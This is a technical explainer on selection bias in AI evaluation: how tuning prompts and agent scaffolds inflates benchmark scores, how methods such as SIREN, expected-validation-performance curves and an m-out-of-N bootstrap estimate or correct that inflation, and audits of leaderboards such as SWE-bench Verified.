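It is unclear whether lock-in does more harm than good. About 14% of late rewrites seemed slightly better than the current version, by less than 1.8 points, and the search accepted almost none of them. But 600 items can't reliably measure differences that small, so the improvements may not be real. In an exploratory comparison with three runs per condition, Hu and Tang drew new selection items every round. The search then accepted twice as many changes, and its final true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Lock-in may have helped because most rewrites were harmful.

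### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two existing programs that improve prompts automatically. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and rewrite the instruction. It builds a pool of candidates this way and returns the one that scores best on a fixed validation set. MIPROv2 uses a model to write a list of instructions at the start, then searches among them. In both cases, the validation set is the selection set. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the instructions. Each figure is the gain in points over the starting instruction, averaged over five runs.

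| Optimiser and task | 16 items: apparent gain | 16 items: true gain | 256 items: apparent gain | 256 items: true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures concern the validation scores that a user sees while running GEPA. They do not cast doubt on the claims of GEPA's developers, who published results on separate test sets.

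A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not improve its instructions. The runs had a fixed budget of scored answers, so a smaller set left room for more candidates. At 2,250 scored answers, GEPA had found 91 candidates with 16 validation items and 9 with 256. The true gains were about the same, so on these tasks the extra candidates roughly made up for the less accurate scores. With 16 items and a strong starting program, the apparent gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gain was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

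MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of instructions whatever the size of the validation set. The larger set's gain on TREC, which averaged 5.6 points and appeared in all five runs, therefore came from better choices from that list. In three of the ten runs with 16 validation items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting instruction.

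The MIPROv2 runs on TREC also show why inflation and overstatement need separate names. Across the 16-item sets, the starting instruction's score ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high. The final scores were inflated by only 0.2 points on average, but the apparent gain was overstated by 5.5 points.

GEPA's overstatement was large, and it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula for a fixed list of candidates predicts. GEPA builds its pool by selecting on the same items it later uses to choose the winner, which the formula doesn't account for. For MIPROv2 with 16 items, the overstatement was somewhat smaller than the formula predicted.

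### What a small audit set can repair

Hu and Tang compared three ways of estimating the true gain in 151 runs with 16 selection items, measuring each estimate's typical error (root-mean-square) against the gain on 300 held-out items. The gain in selection score had a typical error of 15.5 points. Shrinking each accepted gain removed nearly all the average bias but left an error of 10.7 points, because it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items reduced the error to 5.7 points. This audit took 128 extra scored answers, a tenth of the number used in the search.

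The average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 is still large. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduced the error only to 4.4 points. With 256 selection items, the gain in selection score had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit. The selection score gain was still biased upwards by 1.8 points, but the small audit added more error through noise than it removed by correcting this bias. A small audit is therefore most useful when the selection set is also small.

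An evaluator checking a score against a threshold needs to score only the final configuration, which takes half as many runs. To estimate the average result of repeating the whole search, she can use SIREN, the repeated-split protocol from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*.

Hu and Tang later found that even this careful study had not fully separated the two sets. Twelve TREC questions appeared word for word in both the held-out set and the remaining items. Removing them did not change the conclusions.

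### Choosing from a fixed list of prompts

A simpler kind of search tests $N$ prompts on $m$ items and reports the best score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* measures how much this inflates the score on three short classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, whether a sentence is subjective, and the topic of news stories. The models had 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A researcher can simulate many searches from a stored table of which prompts answered which items correctly, without running the models again. The paper varies $N$ from 1 to 100 and $m$ from 20 to 200. Inflation grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, as the formulas predict. It reached 8.8 points on the subjectivity task with 100 prompts and 100 items.

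The paper's pools of more than a hundred prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model appeared to be the most alike, contrary to the paper's hypothesis. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases. This comparison is fair only if the groups were similar in size, because a group of identical prompts counts as one prompt, which is 10% of a group of ten but 1% of a group of a hundred.

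The effective numbers of prompts also fit poorly with the largest inflation, 8.8 points. On 100 items, a score has a standard error of at most 5 points, so four equally good independent prompts would inflate the best score by about 5 points at most. Inflating it by 8.8 points would take about sixteen such prompts, so an evaluator who corrected for 3.5 would correct too little.

On average, though, correcting for the effective number of prompts worked better than correcting for the total number. The paper compares six ways of reporting the winner's score, including cross-fitting and a bootstrap. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot so much that it was worse than no correction. The same correction using the effective number had a mean squared error as low as any other method's.

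The paper then runs a real adaptive search, EvoPrompt, which creates new prompts from high-scoring ones. EvoPrompt's score inflation on each of the three tasks fell within the range that the simulations predicted for 90% of cases. This suggests that, unlike in GEPA, adaptivity added little to the inflation that comes from choosing the highest score, which is partly luck. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only three results and the predicted range is wide.

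*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) uses stored results to compare two ways of dividing a limited number of test questions among eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter model. The configurations differed in sampling temperature, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. When all eight answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best score was on average 3.1 points above the highest true accuracy among them. When each answered a different set of eight questions, the difference was 18.9 points.

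With the average loss from picking the wrong configuration added, these figures become inflation of 3.5 and 21.4 points. If the configurations were equally good, testing each on eight times as many questions would by itself reduce the inflation from 21.4 to about 7.6 points. The further drop to 3.5 probably comes from luck that all the configurations share and from real differences between them. Running every configuration on all 64 tasks takes eight times as many runs as dividing the tasks among them, but it is clearly the better use of the tasks when they are scarce and runs are cheap.

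### From short answers to agents

The experiments so far used small models, short answers and changes to prompts. Selection makes scores too high, and the error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Both effects follow from the arithmetic of selection and should hold for any model. When a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, the final scores with 16 tasks were still 14 to 22 points too high.

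The size of the inflation is harder to generalize to agent scaffolds. Agents' results also vary between runs of the same task, and Hu and Tang expect this extra noise to increase the winner's curse, all else being equal. A scaffold also contains code, which can hold far more task-specific detail than the instructions in the self-rewriting experiments, where the authors asked for fewer than 120 words.

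Agent scaffolds can differ more in true ability than rewrites of one prompt. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions for AI assistants. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffolds. This figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it. The gaps for GPT-5.5 were only 4 to 6 points, which may be luck, since three equally good scaffolds could still score differently.

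If the true rates of three scaffolds are evenly spaced over 28 points, their spread (standard deviation) is 14 points. On fifty tasks with a standard error of 7 points, the reliability ratio would be 0.8, and the winner would keep four-fifths of its apparent lead. Within a round of Hu and Tang's rewriting, the spread was between 0.6 and 9.5 points. An evaluator can therefore learn from prompt experiments that her best agent score is too high, but not by how much.

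### Rewriting an agent's scaffold

Experiments on agents have used far fewer held-out tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a method in which a model reads transcripts of an agent's attempts and rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and memory. They ran it for five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The search began from a scaffold with a single command-line tool.

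The average single-attempt success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7% when the same 89 tasks were used for both the search and the final score. Wang and colleagues then divided the tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the final scaffold and 34 for testing it. On the 34 test tasks, the average was 63.2% before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points.

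They conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, but the gain and the loss are too small to show that. Each figure averages two runs of 34 tasks, so a single attempt changes it by 1.5 points, and the gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt out of 68. If half of the variance in a single result comes from run-to-run luck, the difference between the two scaffolds has a standard error of 5.9 points for one model and 3.4 for the average of three. For that average, a 95% interval around zero runs from about −7 to +7 points, without including uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

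The result is therefore compatible with either a useful true gain of 5 points or a loss of 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points would require about 340 test tasks. The gain of 2.1 points on the search tasks is also only about one standard error, so there may have been little improvement that could disappear on the test tasks.

The paper has stronger evidence that someone who can check the results would do better to spend the same budget on extra attempts than on this kind of scaffold search. The agent solved 82.0% of the tasks when it attempted each one five times with the original scaffold and a test picked out a successful attempt.

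A larger test of AHE found some improvement on new tasks. In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4 and held out the other 450. They compared AHE with their own method, HarnessCompass, which forbids edits that mention particular tasks, tests or libraries.

| Scaffold | Search tasks (%) | Held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 54.0 | 51.6 |
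| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| HarnessCompass | 66.0 | 60.4 |

AHE gained 9.0 points on the search tasks and 3.1 on the held-out tasks, while HarnessCompass gained 12.0 and 8.8. With one run per task and the same assumption about run-to-run luck, a held-out gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so HarnessCompass's gain is well beyond chance but AHE's could be luck. An intermediate version of HarnessCompass, without the final step of merging edits, had the same selection score as the final version (66.0% on the search tasks) but scored 55.8% on the held-out tasks, 4.6 points lower than the final version.

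Some searches gain much more than others partly because they have more room to improve. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier models improve scaffolds for other models, with separate development, validation and test tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the average true gain over 45 runs was 31 points from an empty stub, 10 points from a simple loop that scored 24%, and 1 point from OpenCode, an existing coding scaffold that scored 38%. On GAIA, the gains were 31, 9 and 1 points from starting scores of 0%, 48% and 60%. This matches Hu and Tang's result when they restarted from a good instruction.

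In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final scaffold's test score was below the best validation score seen during the search. With equally hard sets and no selection effect, this should happen in about half of the runs. Ursekar and colleagues caution that the test tasks may have been harder. Most of the optimised scaffolds also lost part of their gain when run with a different model. Scores from a scaffold tuned for last year's model may therefore understate what a new model can do.

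Their software showed the optimising model only a total score on the validation tasks. *VERSE* (2026) describes a scaffold optimiser that tells the model which validation tasks its latest edit fixed or broke. The optimiser also uses these tasks to choose which scaffold to keep, so the paper warns that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy. It tests the chosen scaffold on 108 similar tasks and on 107 newer ones, most of them in other programming languages, in case the similar tasks are too close to those used in the search. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) adds a second set of Terminal-Bench tasks after the first search has finished. GEPA's strong gains on the first set carried over weakly to the second or even turned into losses.

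### Scaffolds rewritten for a single game

Wang and colleagues found much larger benefits when a model could rewrite its scaffold while working on a single task. They tested models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. With 2,000 actions per game, the model could either keep revising its play in a fixed scaffold or also write itself new notes, skills and tools. Rewriting the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The scores measure how efficiently the agent completes levels compared with people.

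Noise between games probably doesn't explain this. Claude did better with rewriting on 19 of the games and worse on four, and its scores improved by an average of 34 points, with a standard error of about 7. The results on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, were less clear. Average scores rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the five.

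These scaffolds were specific to each game, and Wang and colleagues did not test them on others, so the scores are not evidence that a scaffold written for one game would help with another. The scores resemble pass@k in that the agent earned them on the task itself, with feedback as it played. They are evidence of what a model can do when it has time to adapt to one target, as an intruder might by repeatedly probing the same network.

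## Comparing ways to report a tuned system

At the end of a search, the evaluator has several promising configurations and must report one number. She can report the best configuration's score from the search, or re-test that configuration on other tasks. With SIREN, the protocol from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, she instead reports a weighted average over a shortlist. Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with simpler reports in 176 tuning experiments and found it much more accurate, though this result depends heavily on which quantity is treated as the right answer.

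### How SIREN works

The evaluator needs a pool of tasks that the search did not use. She then follows these steps:

1. Freeze a shortlist of $K$ configurations from the search.
2. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
3. Score every configuration on the first half, and turn the scores $S_1,\dots,S_K$ into weights $q_1,\dots,q_K$ that add up to 1.
4. Score every configuration on the second half, and use the weights to average these scores: $Y=\sum_k q_k T_k$, where $T_k$ is the score of configuration $k$.
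5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random divisions, ten in all, and report the average of the ten results.

The weights come from the softmax formula,

$$q_k=\frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{S_l/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. As it approaches zero, the top scorer gets all the weight, which is hard selection. Higher temperatures give soft selection, where every configuration keeps some weight, and a very high temperature makes the weights equal.

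Soft selection makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. A task in the second half affects the result directly through the scores $T_k$, while one in the first half affects it indirectly through the weights. Because the weights change smoothly, a small rise in $S_k$ changes $Y$ by $q_k(T_k-Y)/\tau$ times that rise. SIREN adds up both effects over the ten divisions to get a single number for each task's influence on the result. To imitate a new pool of tasks, it centres these numbers, multiplies each by a random draw from the standard normal distribution and adds them up. Doing this 2,000 times gives a confidence interval without rerunning any model. In one test with 500 tasks, this method was 38 times faster than resampling the tasks and repeating all the divisions, and the intervals were almost the same width.

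This calculation fails with hard selection. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change which configuration wins, so the calculated indirect effect is zero, but near a tie the winner can switch. Zhang and colleagues simulated two configurations tested on 500 tasks. With hard selection, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time at the worst gaps between the two configurations. With soft selection at a temperature of 0.1, they contained it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time across all gaps. The worst gaps were moderate, because a wrong pick does no harm when the configurations are equal and is rare when they are far apart.

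If an evaluator divides the pool only once, an ordinary interval for the held-out score is valid. Smooth weights become useful when she wants to average over many divisions that may produce different winners.

### The reported results

The main experiments used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues tuned eleven small open-weight models with budgets of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 6.5 million tokens. They used two tuning methods: random search, with a shortlist of ten configurations, and the prompt optimiser MIPROv2, run through the DSPy library, with a shortlist of six. The search used 100 questions, and the reporting pool had more than 1,000.

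The study compared SIREN with three reports based on hard selection. The plain winner is the highest score on the whole pool. The single-split report gives the score of a configuration chosen on one part of the pool and tested on the rest. The repeated-split report averages the scores from ten such splits. The table gives the mean error in percentage points, followed by the number of correct verdicts, out of 44, on whether the tuned system beat the untuned default.

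| Subject and tuner | Plain winner | Single split | Repeated splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.1 (21) | +1.6 (35) | +2.2 (29) | 0.0 (42) |
| Math, DSPy | +1.4 (34) | −0.4 (31) | +0.7 (39) | −0.1 (43) |
| Law, random search | +1.9 (15) | +1.7 (20) | +1.2 (27) | +0.1 (42) |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 (40) | +0.4 (35) | +0.1 (40) | −0.2 (40) |

SIREN's verdict was right in 167 of the 176 cases, and the plain winner's was right in 110. But the reference that defines these errors and verdicts is SIREN's own calculation, averaged over 10,000 random divisions of the same questions instead of ten, so SIREN was almost certain to come close to it. The other reports each describe a single configuration, so part of their "error" is the difference between one configuration and a mixture of six or ten.

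That difference can be very large. After the smallest random search on Math, the best configuration of Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4% on the whole pool. The reference was 21.3%, so the plain winner appears to be 11 points too high. The repeated-split report, which scores each pick on questions that did not help choose it, was 32.3%, so almost none of the 11 points came from luck.

The repeated-split report also gives a rough upper limit on average inflation. In each of the four settings, the plain winner's score averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the repeated-split score. Some of this gap arises because repeated splitting chooses on fewer questions and sometimes picks a worse configuration, so the average inflation was probably below 1 point. The plain winner's mean error across all the experiments was 1.85 points, so more than half of it reflects a different target. Low inflation is expected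 with at most ten configurations and over 1,000 questions. On fifty tasks, it would be several times larger.

### Judging each method by its own target

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with a target that matches its own selection rule. Most of SIREN's advantage then disappears:

| Report | Mean error (points) | Mean absolute error (points) | Correct verdicts out of 176 |
|---|---|---|---|
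| Plain winner | +0.22 | 0.22 | 165 |
| Single split | −0.66 | 1.28 | 126 |
| Repeated splits | −0.44 | 0.56 | 148 |
| SIREN | −0.05 | 0.24 | 165 |

This comparison has a flaw that favours the plain winner. It draws new samples from the recorded results, but treats each configuration's average over the whole pool as its true success rate. The plain winner's reported score is one of these averages, so the comparison treats any luck in it as part of the true rate. The plain winner's error of 0.22 points measures only how often new samples would have picked a slightly worse configuration.

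The same assumption makes the split reports look too low. If a configuration scores above its whole-pool average on one half of a fixed pool, it must score below that average on the other half. When one half is used to choose the configuration, its score on the other half will therefore tend to fall below its whole-pool average, even though that score is an unbiased estimate of its performance on new questions. The table is good evidence that the earlier comparison was unequal, but it does not measure the winner's curse.

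Simulations can measure selection bias because the true rates are known. In one, Zhang and colleagues gave 50 configurations the same ability, so hard and soft selection had the same target. On 500 tasks, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, as the earlier formula for shared tasks predicts. An ordinary 95% interval around the score contained the true rate only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high. SIREN's interval contained the true rate 94% of the time.

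SIREN's reported scores were also close to its own target in two smaller experiments with unused questions, both on Law with Qwen3-8B. In the first, it reported 32.7% on average, and the same weighted mixtures scored 32.0% on the unused questions. In the second, the figures were 35.0% and 34.7%. Soft selection lowered scores only slightly, with the mixtures scoring 0.35 points below the single configurations that the tuner returned in the first experiment and 0.8 points below them in the second.

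The choice of target also affects whether tuning appears to have helped. Phi-3.5 scored 19.2% on Math with its default prompt. After the smallest random search, the repeated-split score of the chosen configurations was 23.5%, while SIREN's estimate was 17.4%. In the original comparison, SIREN's verdict that tuning made the model worse is treated as correct. That would be right for someone who gave each new question to a configuration drawn at random from the shortlist according to SIREN's weights. Someone who picked the best configuration and kept it would apparently gain about 4 points.

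### Why the weights are nearly equal

The main experiments used a temperature of 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a configuration that solves every task gets only $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of one that solves none. With a more realistic gap of 0.1, the better configuration gets only 11% more weight.

Suppose nine configurations on a shortlist solve 20% of tasks and a tenth solves 40%. Ignoring noise in the scores, the temperature has this effect:

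| Temperature | Weight of the best configuration | SIREN's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 22.4% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 29.0% |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 40.0% |

At a temperature of 1, the report is barely above the plain average of 22%. For small differences in score, a simple approximation explains why. The weight of configuration $k$ is about

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{S_k-\bar S}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar S$ is the average score. The weighted average is then higher than the plain average by about the variance of the true rates divided by $\tau$. In the earlier example of twenty scaffolds with an average true rate of 30% and a spread of 10 points, the variance is $0.1^2=0.01$, or 1 percentage point. If the evaluator shortlisted all twenty, SIREN would report about 31%. The winner of a search on fifty tasks would truly solve 45.7% on average, and the best available scaffold 48.7%.

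SIREN's published setting is therefore unsuitable for an evaluator who wants to know how capable a model is in its strongest configuration, because it avoids inflation by estimating something much weaker. The reported score also depends on how many poor configurations she leaves on the shortlist, although an attacker would ignore them. If she removed the nine weak configurations from the example above, the score would rise from 22.4% to 40% with no change in the model.

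A lower temperature brings SIREN closer to hard selection but makes its interval less trustworthy, because the calculation assumes that random errors in the scores are small compared with the temperature. If the reporting pool has 50 tasks, each half has 25, and a score near 30% has a standard error of about 9 points. At a temperature of 0.02, an error of that size multiplies a configuration's weight by nearly 100. The simulations that supported SIREN's intervals used a temperature of 0.1 and usually at least several hundred tasks. With a small pool, the evaluator learns more about the strongest configuration by choosing one scaffold before the held-out test and reporting only its score.

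### Reporting a curve instead of a maximum

The highest score also depends on how many configurations someone tried. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two systems were equally good, but one team tested 50 configurations and the other tested three. The team that tested 50 had the higher best score on 500 tasks 94% of the time.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting performance as a curve that shows the expected best score after one trial, two trials and so on. They called it expected validation performance. A researcher who has run $B$ trials can draw the curve without running any more. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(B)}$, and asks what the best score would have been, on average, if she had made only $n$ of the trials. Their formula is

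$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that the best of $n$ random draws is the score in position $i$.

*Show Your Work* gives examples in which the best system depends on the search budget, which a single maximum score does not reveal. On a task of classifying film reviews, a simple logistic regression beat a neural network for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and the neural network won for larger ones. Among three ways of representing words, the simplest was best for budgets under two hours of computing, a richer one from about six hours to a day, and the richer one with extra training for larger budgets such as ten days. For a published question-answering model, the expected best score matched the published one only after about 55 trials, which took 18 days on a graphics processor. The original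 paper had not reported its search effort. *Show Your Work* also found that only 10% of a random sample of fifty conference papers gave the number of trials.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that this formula is too low on average for any $n$ above 1, unless the scores do not vary. It allows the same trial to appear more than once among the $n$ draws, which makes it easier to miss the top score. Averaging over all sets of $n$ different trials removes the bias:

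$$\sum_{i=n}^{B} v_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{B}{n}.$$

When every score is 0 or 1, this is the formula for pass@k. Tang and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for the expected best score were unreliable. With 50 trials, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $n=20$.

Removing the bias can make the estimate less accurate, however. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three formulas in simulations with 30 trials. The unbiased formula varied the most from sample to sample, and the 2019 formula had the lowest mean squared error. They then drew 15 to 30 trials at a time from 100 real ones for two text classifiers. The unbiased formula ranked the worse classifier higher more often than the other two did. In this test $n$ equalled the number of trials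 drawn, so the unbiased estimate was the highest score observed. Dodge and colleagues recommend the 2019 formula.

The choice of formula matters little for the evaluator with twenty scaffolds. If her scores are spread evenly from 36% to 60%, the expected best of all twenty is 60.0% with the unbiased formula and 59.3% with the other. A more serious problem is that both formulas use selection scores, which include luck. The unbiased formula gives her this curve:

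| Scaffolds tried | Her curve (%) | Curve for twenty equally good scaffolds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 5 | 57 | 56 |
| 10 | 59 | 59 |
| 20 | 60 | 61 |

The last column assumes that every scaffold truly solves 48% of tasks and that the scores, each measured on fifty tasks, have independent errors. Luck alone would produce almost the same curve as hers, which looks like steady progress followed by a plateau.

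Both formulas also assume independent random trials. In an adaptive search, the twentieth scaffold may exist only because the seventh did well, so shuffling the scores does not imitate a shorter search. *Show Your Work* makes no claim about budgets larger than the one the researcher used. The formula can never give a value above the highest score already seen, so a flat end to the curve is weak evidence that further work would find nothing better.

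An evaluator can use SIREN to draw a curve for an adaptive search by choosing a few budgets in advance, running the tuner at each one and applying the protocol to each shortlist. SIREN uses the same random multiplier for a given task at every budget, because an easy task raises the whole curve. This produces a simultaneous band, which is meant to contain the entire curve 95% of the time. The band accounts for luck in the reporting tasks but not in the search, so another run of the tuner could produce a curve outside it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search in one small experiment. The 95% interval for the difference between one search's weighted mixture and the average configuration from repeated searches ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, too wide to show that the two were equivalent.

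Near-equal weights can also change the shape of the curve. These are the results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B on Math with random search:

| Token budget | Plain winner | Repeated splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 32.4 | 32.3 | 21.3 |
| 1.5 million | 33.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| 3 million | 32.9 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| 6.5 million | 32.2 | 31.1 | 32.0 |

SIREN's curve rises by almost 10 points between the first two budgets. The best configuration hardly improves, so most of the rise must come from the other configurations on the shortlist.

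To draw a curve for the strongest configuration, the evaluator can save the current winner after one, five, ten and twenty scaffolds, then score all four on held-out tasks once the search is over. If every scaffold has a true solve rate of 30%, the held-out curve will be flat on average, even though the best selection score rises from 30% to 42%. If the true solve rates have a spread of 10 points, the average held-out score will rise from 30% to 40%, 43% and 46%, while the best selection score rises from 30% to 44%, 48% and 52%. The evaluator should publish all four held-out scores, not just the highest.

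## Audits of public leaderboards

A public leaderboard scores systems from many teams on the same tasks and ranks them by score. Nobody knows the systems' true success rates or how many attempts each team discarded. But many leaderboards publish which entry solved which task, and Xu and colleagues used these records to estimate how much luck adds to the top score. They covered 14 benchmarks from five families, including software repair, customer service and instruction following. They estimate that luck adds between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score, and more than 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks.

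### Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark has

Their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, imitates new editions of a benchmark by redrawing from its $N$ tasks:

1. Choose a number $m$ smaller than $N$. Xu and colleagues use $N^{0.9}$ rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
2. Draw $m$ tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep all entries' results on each drawn task together.
3. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
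4. Take the new winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because scores on $m$ tasks are noisier than scores on $N$.

The result is the estimated inflation of the top score. Doing the same with whichever entry comes second, third and so on gives an adjustment for every position.

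The ordinary bootstrap, which draws all $N$ tasks, underestimates the inflation when the leaders are tied. Suppose all the entries are equally good, so that every difference between their scores is luck. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as true rates, so the lucky leader has an advantage in every resample and often comes first without any new luck. The entries appear to have a spread of one standard error, so by the earlier formula for configurations that differ, the bootstrap estimate is on average only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the true inflation.

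With fewer tasks, the noise in each resample grows but the head start stays the same size, so it matters less. The same formula, after rescaling, gives the share of the inflation that the method finds among tied entries as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m/N}}.$$

This is 81% when each resample has 268 of the 500 tasks and 98% when it has 22. But very small resamples also hide real differences between models. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true success rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model nearly always won, so the true inflation was below 0.01 points. The method still subtracted 0.18 points with 268 tasks per resample and 0.82 points with 41.

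The proof that the method works assumes a fixed list of entries, tasks drawn independently from one population, and entries that fall into tiers. True rates are exactly equal within a tier, and the gaps between tiers do not shrink as the benchmark grows. If $m$ grows without limit while $m/N$ falls to zero, the bias left after the adjustment shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$. But with $m=N^{0.9}$, $m/N$ falls so slowly that it reaches one tenth only at ten billion tasks. The support for using this setting on a few hundred tasks therefore comes more from tests than from the proof.

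In a test on the 200 random half-splits described earlier, adjusting the top score reduced its average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. The results were worse on two benchmarks with only 25 tasks in each half. On one, the top score was still 3.2 points too high after the adjustment, and on the other it went from 4.4 points too high to 1.6 too low. The 200 splits of each benchmark reuse the same tasks, so they are far from 200 independent checks.

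In a simulation fitted to SWE-bench Verified, where the true rates were known, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The m-out-of-N bootstrap removed 85% of this bias and the ordinary bootstrap 68%, close to what the formula gives for tied entries. Adjustment reduced the typical error of a single score much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because it can't remove the chance variation in which tasks were drawn.

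### The top of SWE-bench Verified

The 173 entries in the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified are combinations of a model and a scaffold. Two entries, both built on Claude Opus 4.5, tied for first place with 79.2% of the 500 tasks. The adjustment lowers both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. Because the two entries tied, those 0.9 points are the average of the adjustments for first and second place. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points, or 1.91 with the smallest resamples that Xu and colleagues tried. Their default setting gave the lowest estimate of the six settings they compared on all 14 benchmarks. The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points with the default setting and from 0.35 to 6.13 with the smallest resamples.

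During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of these rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, which makes them weak evidence of progress. This doesn't show that the seven records were false, because luck had also inflated the previous leader's score, and some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. McNemar's test, described earlier, is a better check. Suppose the new leader solved 22 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 18 that the old one solved, for a lead of four tasks. If the two entries were equally good and disagreed on 40 tasks, the new one would lead by at least four about a third of the time.

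Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER, which adds information about rank to the adjusted scores. The two leaders of SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. RULER gives each entry an interval that covers at least 80% of its resampled ranks. For both leaders, this interval is 1 to 6. RULER then works down the leaderboard, adding entries to a tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries.

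The size of the top tier is a rough estimate. Covering 99% of the resampled ranks would enlarge it to 29 entries. On the other hand, RULER takes the ranks directly from resamples of 268 tasks, in which scores vary about 1.4 times as much as on 500. The tasks also come from only 12 software repositories. When Xu and colleagues used a calculation based on all 500 tasks and let the tasks from each repository become easier or harder together, the top tier shrank to four entries. The estimated inflation rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, so it is better established than the size of the tier.

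The other benchmarks show what affects the size of the adjustment. In this selection, Tau2 tests customer-service agents, LiveBench tests language models on several kinds of question, and WildBench uses prompts like those of real users:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Adjusted (%) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
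| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

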